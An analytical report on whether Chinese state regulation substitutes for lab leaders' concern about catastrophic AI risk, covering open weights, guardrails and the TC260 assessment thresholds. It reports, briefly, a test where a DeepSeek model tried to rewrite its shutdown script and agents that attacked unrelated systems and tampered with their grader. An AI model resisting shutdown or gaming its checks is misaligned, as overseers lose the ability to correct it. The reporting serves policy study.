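# Safety conduct at Chinese frontier AI labs: state regulation and leaders' beliefs

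## The companies, their models and the question

DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and Moonshot are Chinese companies that train large language models, the general-purpose AI systems behind chatbots and programming assistants. All four are frontier labs, with models at or near the highest level of ability. Such models may carry catastrophic risks, meaning very large harm through a biological weapon, a major cyberattack, or a loss of control in which people can no longer reliably steer, correct or shut down a system. Chinese rules require companies to put public generative AI services through a state assessment before launch, which most Western labs do not have to do. The leaders of the four companies seldom speak of catastrophe. This raises the question of whether state rules can make a lab careful if fear of catastrophe does not motivate its leader to be.

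The answer matters outside China because many people elsewhere build on these models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers. In September 2025, 63% of the new models that people adapted from someone else's were based on a Chinese model.

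### Four companies

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and first raised a large sum from outsiders in June 2026. A second round that autumn raised between 100 and 105.5 billion yuan (up to about $15.8 billion) at a valuation of about 615.5 billion yuan, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). Liang still holds about 67% of the company. The 31 outside investors, led by Tencent and the battery maker CATL, bought into a partnership that Liang controls, so they share in the gains but have little say in decisions. State-owned investors provided about 27% of the second round, compared with 2% of the first, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which cites the American outlet The Information. At the round's valuation, that 27% amounts to less than 5% of DeepSeek. Any influence the Chinese state has over DeepSeek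 therefore probably comes from regulation rather than ownership.

DeepSeek's current model family, V4, runs from a preview in April 2026 to V4.1-Flash-1017 on 17 October, according to the company's release list for developers (DeepSeek, 2026). The company routinely publishes its models' weights and did so long before V4. Liang's stated aim is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of what a person can do. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that he repeated this aim to investors several times in May.

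Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where its co-founder Tang Jie is a professor. Its backers before it went public included Alibaba, Tencent and several city governments' investment funds. Its shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026, and by June the company was worth about $80 billion, based on figures in *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (Dina, 2026). Its models are called GLM. Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5 in February 2026 but has been slower to release those of its successors. GLM-5.4 became available to coding-plan subscribers on 23 November and to API customers on 2 December. Its weights were still unpublished in late November, when Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quoted the company's plan to release them "after completing necessary safety hardening". *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*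 (Lü, 2026) reported that Zhipu's management expected to launch GLM-5.5 in December with about 3 trillion parameters, four times the present size.

Unlike the other companies, Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud-computing group, listed in New York and Hong Kong, for which AI models are one business among many. Eddie Wu became its chief executive in 2023. Its Qwen family includes models of many sizes. By Meinhardt and colleagues' count, Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face. Alibaba released the Qwen3 models of 2025 under a permissive licence, but it has kept its largest models, labelled Max, on its own servers.

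Moonshot is a Beijing start-up led by its founder, Yang Zhilin, and Alibaba was an early investor. It raised $3.5 billion in July 2026 at a valuation of $35 billion and immediately began seeking more at $50 billion, ahead of a possible Hong Kong listing, according to *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose title gives the valuation in Singapore dollars. Moonshot's models are called Kimi, and it released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July. In October it released an upgrade, K3.1 Pro, and deliberately limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, as China Daily reported in *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). K3.1 Pro's weights became public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

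Tencent (the owner of WeChat), ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), the start-up MiniMax and the search company Baidu also train their own large models.

### Open weights and hosted services

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. A developer can sell access to the model or give away its weights, and most of the Chinese labs do both at once. DeepSeek charges $0.15 per million tokens (word fragments) of fresh off-peak input to V4.1-Flash, and it also releases the weights under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use (Franzen 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*).

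In a hosted service, the developer's machines process the user's request. The developer can filter the request before it reaches the model, filter the answer, keep logs, close the account of a user who keeps asking for malware, and swap in a corrected model overnight. These filters and monitors, known as guardrails, are separate programs from the model, so someone who downloads the weights doesn't get them. That person can run the model on private or rented machines, where the developer can't monitor its use or recall it.

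The file does contain whatever the developer trained into the model, such as refusing requests for weapon designs. But further training can remove those refusals, and CSIS, an American think tank, warned in *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* that users of an open model can alter its safety mechanisms along with everything else. It is harder for users to add knowledge that the lab left out of the training data, though a determined user with the right data can try.

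Guardrails can make a large difference to how a model behaves. In late November 2026 Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down. It did so 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A regulator who inspects only the hosted service therefore sees the safer version of the model. DeepSeek now judges hosted and open releases separately, under the risk policy it published on 3 December 2026. If it plans to open a model, it tests that model without the service's guardrails, as Liu (2026) explained in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

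### What *anquan* means

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), where English has "safety" and "security". It can mean protection from accidents, protection from hackers, or the security of the state, which in official usage includes the political security of Communist Party rule. A Chinese text on "AI *anquan*" may concern any or all of these.

A pledge from December 2024 shows how the word *anquan* can mislead English readers. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed it. Its Chinese title refers to AI *anquan* commitments, and the English version has "AI safety and security", which suggests rogue systems and engineered viruses to readers who follow the debate about catastrophic risk. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw in the pledge a surprising consensus between leading developers in China and the West on the need for safeguards.

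Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, objected in 2025 that Singer and others had imagined some of this agreement. Colville compared the pledge with a national standard that also uses the word *anquan*. The standard lists 31 main *anquan* risks for generative AI, starting with violations of "core socialist values". One of the bodies behind the standard also helped write sample questions that class efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as threats to national unity. Ten of the seventeen signatories had contributed to the standard, so they knew this meaning well.

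Colville's evidence is strong on what *anquan* covers in regulation but weaker on what the companies meant by it in the pledge, since a firm can help write a censorship test and also worry about bioweapons. It is safer to check which risk the word refers to in each case. 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) reports that Zhipu would open the programming interface after an *anquan* assessment, which could equally mean a test of the model's hacking skills or of its political answers. DeepSeek's December policy is clearer because it names four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

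### What counts as safety conduct

Safety conduct is what a lab observably does about the risks of its models. A lab can test a model for dangerous abilities before release, or let outsiders do so, and publish the results. It can add safeguards in training or around the hosted service. It can also delay a release, restrict it to some users, or withhold it. In August 2026, Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks for further safety evaluation (TechNode, 2026). Western labs have recently paused or postponed training as well. Liu notes that OpenAI said on 18 November that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic has moved the start of training for its next model from November to January.

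This list excludes speeches and signed statements because they are evidence of what a leader believes or wants others to think. A lab can sign a pledge without changing how it builds or releases a model.

Publication is part of a lab's safety conduct and also the main way outsiders learn about the rest of it. A lab may test a model thoroughly and publish nothing, whether to protect commercial secrets, because the results went to a regulator, or because a list of the model's dangerous skills could help people misuse it. A short technical report is therefore poor evidence that no one ran the tests. It is just as easy to read too much into a published policy, which is a commitment about future behaviour. DeepSeek's policy will be stronger evidence once the company has held back or altered a model because of it. Liu has the same reservation about all such company commitments, especially where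 safety and revenue conflict.

Motives are even harder to observe. A lab that sells hosted access for several weeks before releasing the weights for free gains time for tests and is the model's only supplier during that period. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 in this order, which is consistent with both motives.

### The question

Leaders of some Western labs, such as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, say they test and delay models and fund safety research because they believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. If that explanation is right, a lab whose leader lacks this belief should be less cautious, unless something else makes it cautious. In China, the obvious candidate is the state. This report uses "substitution" to mean the claim that Chinese regulation produces the conduct that would otherwise depend on a leader's belief.

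Regulation can substitute for leaders' beliefs only if the rules address catastrophic risks and cover model weights. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a strict regime may be aimed at other risks. If the rules don't cover weights, a lab can meet every requirement for its hosted service and then publish the same model without guardrails. Leaders' silence is also weak evidence of what they believe, because a Chinese founder may fear catastrophe and see no advantage in talking about it. A lab's caution could then come from its founder's beliefs even when it appears to come from regulation. This possibility is most serious at DeepSeek, where Liang has enough votes to impose whatever caution he privately favours.

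The main alternative view is that labs everywhere respond to what their models can do and what their competitors are doing, without belief or law playing much of a role. Zhipu's conduct in August fits this view well. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws. A similar jump in ability would give a lab in California the same reason to wait. Chinese labs would then look less cautious than American ones while their models were weaker, and the gap in caution would close as their models caught up.

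Competition can make a lab more cautious or less. Corporate customers and stock-market investors have reason to prefer a supplier that does not cause a disaster, but rivals who give their models away make it harder to hold back. Baidu's chief executive had been one of the most vocal Chinese advocates of closed models, yet the company released the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025, which Meinhardt and colleagues attribute to competitive pressure. Under its safety policy, DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model then available. If the new model is weaker in a given area of risk, it faces only the lightest of three levels of review there, presumably because a weaker model adds little to the existing danger. A rival's release can therefore loosen DeepSeek's review requirements even if neither Chinese law nor Liang's beliefs change.

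## What Chinese and Western lab leaders have said about catastrophic risk

Chinese lab leaders' own statements mostly support the premise that they rarely talk about catastrophe. The clearest exception is Tang Jie of Zhipu, who told his staff in July 2026 that safety constraints must become firmer as models become stronger. The other leaders have usually described machines that outperform people or improve themselves as something to look forward to, though some of their employees have been more pessimistic.

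### Liang Wenfeng and DeepSeek's staff

Liang says very little in public, so his silence about catastrophic risk would mean little on its own. When DeepSeek sent a researcher to a conference in November 2025, tech360.tv noted that Liang had not appeared in public since a televised meeting with Xi Jinping that February. But in July 2026 someone leaked a transcript of his 20 May meeting with potential investors.

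Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site that published the transcript, warned that it was produced by speech-recognition software, then tidied by an AI tool, and does not distinguish between speakers. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*), but an institution that invested in the company vouched for it, according to Li and Wen (2026, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*).

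ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* observed that the dangers of AGI never came up in nearly four hours of talk. Liang had openings to raise them. According to a collection of his comments by the Chinese outlet elsewhere (2026), he told the investors that once models can keep learning, the world may reach a "gradual singularity", in which a model can do everything a person can, including developing more advanced models. He also said that DeepSeek would release the weights of even its strongest model, because he saw no benefit in keeping it closed. His one stated worry about outsiders who took the weights was that they would fail to get the model running, according to iFeng Tech's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026).

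Liang often talked about "restraint", by which he meant commercial restraint rather than caution about the technology. This included keeping prices low, releasing open weights, and not trying to turn DeepSeek's sudden popularity in early 2025 into a large consumer business. He said this would make the company more likely to reach AGI.

In this pitch, Liang told investors that he did not want to maximise profit and that full commercialisation was a long way off. A pitch may not reveal a speaker's fears, but Liang was not simply saying what investors wanted to hear, which makes it more telling that he expressed no fears about AI. The omission also fits his earlier account of his motives. In May 2023 he told DarkWaves, in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), that AGI was probably one of the hardest things his team could do next, and he gave that as a reason to attempt it.

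DeepSeek's employees have said more. Chen Deli, a senior researcher, took Liang's place at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025. *Future Bright for AI, Dark for Humanity* reported that he was extremely positive about the technology but negative about its possible effect on society. Chen expected AI to threaten some jobs within five to ten years, and said technology companies should then act as "whistle-blowers" by warning the public which skills were losing value. In ten to twenty years, he thought, AI might replace enough human labour to destabilise the social order, and companies would then have to become "guardians" of human safety (Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* gives the fullest account). His warning was serious, but it was mainly about unemployment, and he did not describe people losing the ability to shut a system down.

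In September 2026, Liu Shengyu, an engineer who worked on V4.1, opposed Western proposals to slow AI development because he was more afraid that a few American companies would control the strongest systems. He compared an Anthropic monopoly on AGI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, according to the Russian security news site SecurityLab (2026), which stressed that Liu was giving a personal view. The comparison only makes sense if AI could be as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, and Liu evidently thinks it could be. His remedy is to give it to everyone, which is close to the opposite of what someone worried about misuse would recommend.

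### Tang Jie and Zhang Peng at Zhipu

Tang's letter to Zhipu's staff, dated 11 July 2026, named four "peaks" on the way to AGI: long-running tasks, self-organising teams of AI agents, models that train themselves, and safety governance. National Business Daily (2026) reported that he planned to put resources on the scale of ten billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) into mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings that lead a model to a decision. This is a very large sum for Zhipu, whose platform for selling model access was earning revenue at a rate of about 1.7 billion yuan a year in March 2026, according to Wallstreetcn (2026). Zhipu's accounts over the next two years should show whether Tang meant the figure literally.

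Under the letter's third peak, Tang also wanted to let a system rewrite its own code inside a secure sandbox, so that human engineers would no longer limit how fast it evolved. Many safety researchers would consider this dangerous in itself. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, had earlier signed a stricter-sounding statement, issued in Beijing in March 2024 by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. The signatories agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. A sandbox under human supervision might meet that condition, but requiring an engineer to approve each change would impose the kind of speed limit Tang wanted to remove.

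Zhang's signature is the strongest evidence that the head of a major Chinese lab has taken loss of control seriously, because the statement named specific red lines and he signed it alongside scientists who had warned of extinction. But he does not seem to expect the danger soon. In September 2025 he told reporters that AI might surpass people in some respects by 2030 but would probably fall well short of full superintelligence.

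Tang's letter can also be read as a message to the stock market. Shares in Zhipu's rival MiniMax had just collapsed, and Zhipu's own value had fallen from a peak above HK$1 trillion to about HK$730 billion, according to Jiang (2026), in *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI*. A commentary on Huxiu argued that Tang wanted investors to value Zhipu as an AGI company, not as a seller of programming software. On that reading, Tang included safety research because it makes Zhipu resemble Anthropic. This explains the letter's timing well but the choice of interpretability less well, since Tang could have courted investors with the other three peaks alone. The journalists who introduced the letter on Wallstreetcn listed only those three and left out safety.

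The prospectus for Zhipu's January 2026 listing is weaker evidence of what the company's leaders believe. Lawyers write the risk section of a prospectus to protect the company from later legal claims, so they have reason to include dangers that no one in management worries about.

### Eddie Wu and Yang Zhilin

Wu gave his best-known speech on the subject at Alibaba's cloud conference in September 2025. He said AGI was certain but only a starting point, and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. He described three stages: AI learns from people, then assists them by acting on its own, and finally becomes a superintelligence that improves itself and surpasses people across the board. He presented this last stage as the goal of a business plan, and promoted Alibaba's spending on data centres in the same speech.

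At a forum in Beijing in January 2026, Yang described asking Kimi, Moonshot's own model, whether people should keep developing AGI if it might threaten humanity. Kimi's answer was that they should, because giving up would limit what civilisation could achieve, and that they should control the risks along the way. Yang quoted this with approval. So he knows the argument about catastrophe and has a reply to it, but quoting a chatbot also let him avoid saying how large he thinks the risk is.

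### What Western leaders have said

Dario Amodei has gone further than other Western lab heads in turning his concerns into a plan. In an essay on 12 September 2026, he wrote that leading labs must slow the growth of their models' capabilities. According to SecurityLab's summary, his two main reasons were that models were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and that in one experiment autonomous agents had attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to interfere with the mechanism that graded them. Amodei wanted labs to give independent reviewers access like that of their own risk staff, then agree on common limits, and finally persuade governments to extend verifiable rules worldwide.

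Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the idea and promised reviewers similar access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right" (Global Times, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown*, 2026). On 30 November Amodei followed with five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Liang had described much the same process to his investors in May as a step on the road map. Altman wrote that OpenAI's own slowdown had put it at a real competitive disadvantage (Kanchwala, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, 2026).

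Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and ran it under Google, resigned from Google on 5 August 2026. He planned to work on drug discovery and study AGI's effects on society. ChinaTalk, drawing on Sebastian Mallaby's biography, describes him as convinced that powerful technology should stay with the people who understand it best. Liang's promise to publish his strongest model suggests the opposite view.

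Other Western leaders have been as relaxed about catastrophic risk as anyone in China. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC in 2023 that the idea of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous". Arthur Mensch, who runs the French lab Mistral, said in 2024 that talk of AGI was about creating God, and that he was an atheist. In 2017, Mark Zuckerberg called people who drummed up doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". By July 2025, when Meta was pursuing superintelligence, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it opened. All three have argued publicly for open weights, which Liang also favors. A lab's release strategy may predict what its leader says about catastrophe better than its nationality does. Leaders could be more willing to release weights because they doubt the danger,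 or less inclined to dwell on the danger because they release weights.

### Who signed the open letters

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it. The best-known Chinese signatories were academics, among them Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, a former president of Baidu, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Liang of DeepSeek and Yang of Moonshot did not sign, but their companies were new and had yet to release a model, so few people would have thought to ask them. Musk did not sign either, though in March he had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models. He founded xAI the same year.

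A second statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk did not. Several Western lab leaders had endorsed the first statement, which expressed concern, but like their Chinese counterparts they did not endorse a ban. Both Chinese and Western academics were more willing to sign than lab leaders.

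A Chinese founder would have found it almost impossible to endorse Amodei's essay, the main call for an AI slowdown in September 2026. Amodei also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world, and that American labs should not slow down so much that Chinese labs caught up. Within two days, China's Foreign Ministry accused him of fearmongering, according to *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026). Liang's company depends on scarce Nvidia chips, so endorsing the essay would have meant backing a plan to cut off his own supply, as well as contradicting his government. The absence of Chinese lab leaders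 from the list of Amodei's supporters is therefore very weak evidence about whether they fear catastrophe.

### Why Chinese leaders say so little

The simplest explanation is that Chinese lab leaders are not very worried. Liang's remarks to investors are the strongest evidence for this, because he spoke at length and behind closed doors. Wu's speech is also consistent with it. At Zhipu, Tang's letter and Zhang's signature are evidence against it, and Yang's remarks suggest that he has considered the danger and decided to go ahead. The explanation therefore fits some leaders better than it fits the group as a whole.

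Another possibility is that founders are careful not to speak ahead of the Communist Party. Thorbecke (2025), in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, pointed out that Chen's warning about jobs touched a topic Beijing had spent years trying to suppress, so a company does take some risk in saying such things. But loss of control does not seem to be a forbidden subject. At a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026, Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI strategy, rejected a slowdown but said that restrictions should target systems that might rewrite their own goals. The Party's theory journal had warned in November that frontier models were showing signs of escaping human constraints. Supporting an American plan to slow down would be politically awkward, but a founder can talk about loss of control without doing that.

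If fear of the Party explains the silence, leaders should speak more freely once officials have spoken. DeepSeek's risk policy, which names loss of control, came out on 3 December, a few weeks after the journal's warning. That timing fits the explanation, but a company probably needs more than a few weeks to write such a policy. Comparing what the same person says at home and at closed scientific meetings abroad would give better evidence. A founder who is candid only at the closed meetings is being careful in public, but if he is bland in both places, he may not be concerned. Liang's meeting offers only half of this comparison, because state-linked investors may have been in the room.

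Commercial motives are harder to identify because they can lead a company either to avoid the subject or to raise it. A company that wants to reassure customers and shareholders has reason to avoid it. Yet Tang raised it when he needed investors' confidence, and the Global Times accused American executives of using safety talk to protect their market position. Liang's behaviour after the leak is also inconclusive. According to Fortune (2026), he paused DeepSeek's next round of fundraising partly out of frustration at the online reports, but those reports dealt with Nvidia chips and business strategy, so his anger shows that he values secrecy in general. Moonshot may soon provide clearer evidence. If Yang stops mentioning danger as a Hong Kong listing approaches and returns to it afterwards, commercial motives are the likely reason.

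In September 2026, Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, offered another explanation: Chinese developers may not yet be able to perceive the risks that American labs report, because they have less computing power and weaker models. He concluded that they might need to "speed up their pace" until they could feel those risks too (Stan 2026, *'Speed up their pace'*). Huawei sells AI chips, so Xu has an interest in that conclusion. But Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab also thought that people at American labs might see more dangerous things because progress there was faster and closer to the frontier.

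Only this explanation predicts that leaders' warnings should follow jumps in their models' abilities, regardless of what officials say or how the share price moves. Zhipu's delay of GLM-5.3 fits that prediction, though it concerns the company's conduct rather than its leaders' speech. The labs' internal records would be more revealing than further interviews. A founder who privately feared catastrophe would probably have funded work on loss of control before any regulator or customer asked for it or any test showed danger, and the dates on budgets and hiring plans would show whether he did.

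## China's generative AI rules: what a service must pass before launch

A Chinese lab must satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, before it opens a chatbot to the Chinese public. Seven central government ministries and agencies issued the main rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August.

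The pass marks come from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, not from the Interim Measures. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) was the first version of the test. Its successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, and took effect on 1 November 2025. Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax helped draft the first version, and DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax helped draft the second. Moonshot did not help draft either version.

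Imagine that a lab in Hangzhou has just trained a large model and wants to turn it into a chatbot.

### From the lab to the public

The Interim Measures do not apply while a model stays inside the company. Article 2 applies them to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. A lab therefore does not have to file anything under these rules to train a model of any size, let its engineers write code with it, or even have it help build the next model, which is the kind of self-improvement that Amodei wants to slow.

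The exemption ends when the lab opens the model to the public, whether through an app or a programming interface. The rules then also cover the data the model was trained on. Article 7 requires providers to use lawfully sourced data, respect intellectual property and have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal information. Foreign companies that serve mainland users must meet the same rules. If they don't, Article 20 lets the CAC call on other agencies to take technical measures against them, which in practice means blocking.

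The Interim Measures do not mention open weights. They regulate people who use a model to provide a service, and weights generate nothing until someone runs them, so the most natural reading is that a lab can post weights on Hugging Face before launching any chatbot without a filing. CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China’s Growing AI Oversight* (2025), a cryptocurrency site's summary of a paper in *Science* by researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba, also describes open-source AI as exempt. According to the summary, the researchers warned that the exemption could create risks without careful management. But only the research exemption is explicit in the Interim Measures. The exemption for open weights depends on how officials interpret the word "service", and they could change that interpretation without changing the law.

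Anyone who offers the downloaded model to the Chinese public takes on a provider's duties. The lab therefore benefits indirectly from filing the model if it wants Chinese businesses to build on it. TC260's 2024 test required companies that built on someone else's foundation model to use one that its developer had filed. The 2025 standard omits this requirement, but an app that calls a filed model still has an easier route to approval, since it only has to register with a local cyberspace office. Filing doesn't matter to users who don't offer the model to the Chinese public, such as a start-up serving customers in Brazil or a Chinese factory that runs the model only for its own staff.

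### What the provider answers for

Once the chatbot is public, Article 9 makes the lab responsible for its output as the producer of that content. Article 4 requires the content to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans incitement to subversion or separatism, the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, and fake and harmful information. Providers must also prevent discrimination, respect other people's rights and trade secrets, and take effective steps to make answers more accurate.

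The CAC's first draft, released in April 2023, was stricter. It would have required developers to ensure the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all training data and output, a standard that a Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy calls effectively impossible. Chinese scholars published objections, and large companies, especially Baidu, lobbied quietly. The final text requires only "effective measures" to increase those qualities in the training data. The industry therefore helped to soften the rules that the labs must follow, so the regulator did not simply impose caution on reluctant companies.

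If a lab discovers that a user is breaking the law with its chatbot, Article 14 requires it to act, for instance by warning the user, limiting functions or suspending the service. The lab must also keep records and report the activity to the authorities. These duties would cover dangerous misuse such as writing malware or planning a poisoning. But they begin when the lab discovers the activity, and the article doesn't specify how hard the lab must look for it.

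The Interim Measures' own penalties are mild. Article 21 first applies the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. Where those laws don't cover a violation, officials can warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. Suspension would hurt a lab that depends on the service for revenue far more than a modest fine would.

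### Assessment and filing

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and a filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define the phrase, but a general chatbot with a mass audience falls under almost any reading of it. The requirement depends on a service's possible influence on the public, not on the model's abilities, so a company has to file for a weak chatbot that discusses the news but not for a far stronger model it uses only in its own laboratories.

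Under the TC260 procedure of 2024, the lab could do the assessment itself or hire an outside assessor. It marked each requirement as met, not met or not applicable, and attached evidence. If it did the assessment itself, three people had to sign the report: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal part. A lab could report that it only partly met the requirements if it explained the gaps and how it planned to close them. The 2025 standard drops the signatures and reads more like an inspector's manual, with instructions to pull records at random, open the app and interview the staff who monitor it.

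The lab then applies through its local cyberspace office. If the application succeeds, the CAC adds the service to a public list, and the app must display the model's name and filing number.

The list has grown quickly. CoinCentral gives 302 services for December 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 by the end of 2025, and 第一财经's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports 988 by 30 June 2026. The 20 November notice from the CAC (国家网信办), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), counts 1,245 filed services by 31 October, plus 955 apps and functions that had gone through the lighter local registration.

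The same notice records 133 new filings in September and October but only one change to an existing filing. DeepSeek and Moonshot both released new model versions in October. Unless the labs filed such versions as new services, most updates apparently reach the public without a new entry on the national list. This would fit the national standard, which requires providers to organise their own reassessment after an important update. A lab might therefore undergo its closest official scrutiny when it launches its first chatbot, years before its models become dangerous.

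### What the test measures

The national standard lists 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
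| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | physical or mental health, reputation, privacy | 20 |
| Unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

The checks begin with the training data. Before collecting from a source such as a website, the lab must sample it, and if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy" (broadly, anything in the first four groups), the lab may not use the source. After collection, it must sample the data again and apply the same limit, then filter everything that remains. Assessors then review at least 4,000 randomly chosen items for each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. They also run keyword filters or classifiers (models that sort content into categories) over at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean.

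For the model itself, the lab needs three banks of questions, which it should update at least monthly:

- at least 2,000 questions that cover all 31 risks and test whether the answers are acceptable;
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, covering the 17 risks in the first two groups;
- at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, history and national heroes.

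Because of the third question bank, a lab cannot pass with a model that refuses every sensitive question. The model has to discuss Chinese history acceptably.

Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from the first bank and grade the answers by hand, then grade another sample of at least 1,000 by keyword or classifier. In each sample, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. Assessors also draw at least 300 questions from each of the other banks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

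The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. If assessors follow that definition, a lab can't pass the 90% test just by adding a filter that deletes bad answers, so it has to train the model to give acceptable ones. The effects of that training remain in the released weights unless someone trains them away. A regulator who follows the standard is therefore assessing something closer to the downloadable model than to the chatbot with its filters, but only for the listed risks.

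### What a pass leaves open

The Hangzhou lab's model would pass with 100 bad answers to 1,000 questions, a score of 90%. It could also answer 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse and still pass.

The test is a reasonably precise measure of how often a model gives acceptable answers. A model with a true rate of 88% would pass a single sample by luck in only about 3% of attempts, and one with a true rate of 92% would fail in about 1%.

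However, a model can pass on average while failing completely on one subject. If the question banks are the minimum size, a model that fails every question about terrorism but no others will usually pass both tests. Terrorism accounts for 50 of the 2,000 questions in the first bank, so a sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them, and the model will score roughly 97.5%. It accounts for 20 of the 500 questions that the model should refuse, so a sample of 300 will include about 12, and up to 15 failures are allowed. An official who read the answers would presumably object, but the pass marks alone would not stop the launch.

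Rare failures are even harder to detect. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer, such as a working recipe for a nerve agent, to one in every 10,000 questions of the kind in the bank. The chance that 1,000 questions produce no such answer is (1 − 0.0001)^1,000, or about 90%. If one does appear, it lowers the model's score by a tenth of a percentage point. Yet a million similar questions from the public would produce about 100 dangerous answers. Even a perfect score on 1,000 questions is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to about one in 330. The lab would need about three million safe answers in a row to show by random sampling that the rate was below one in a million.

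A pass rate suits harms that add up gradually, such as insults or factual errors, where halving the number of bad answers roughly halves the damage. But a single accurate weapon recipe given to the wrong person may be enough to cause serious harm. Labs that test for such dangers usually have specialists try to extract the worst answer they can, and they treat a single success as a serious finding. The standard requires a separate bank of questions that can provoke risky output, or a comparable measure, during training, but it sets no pass mark for that work.

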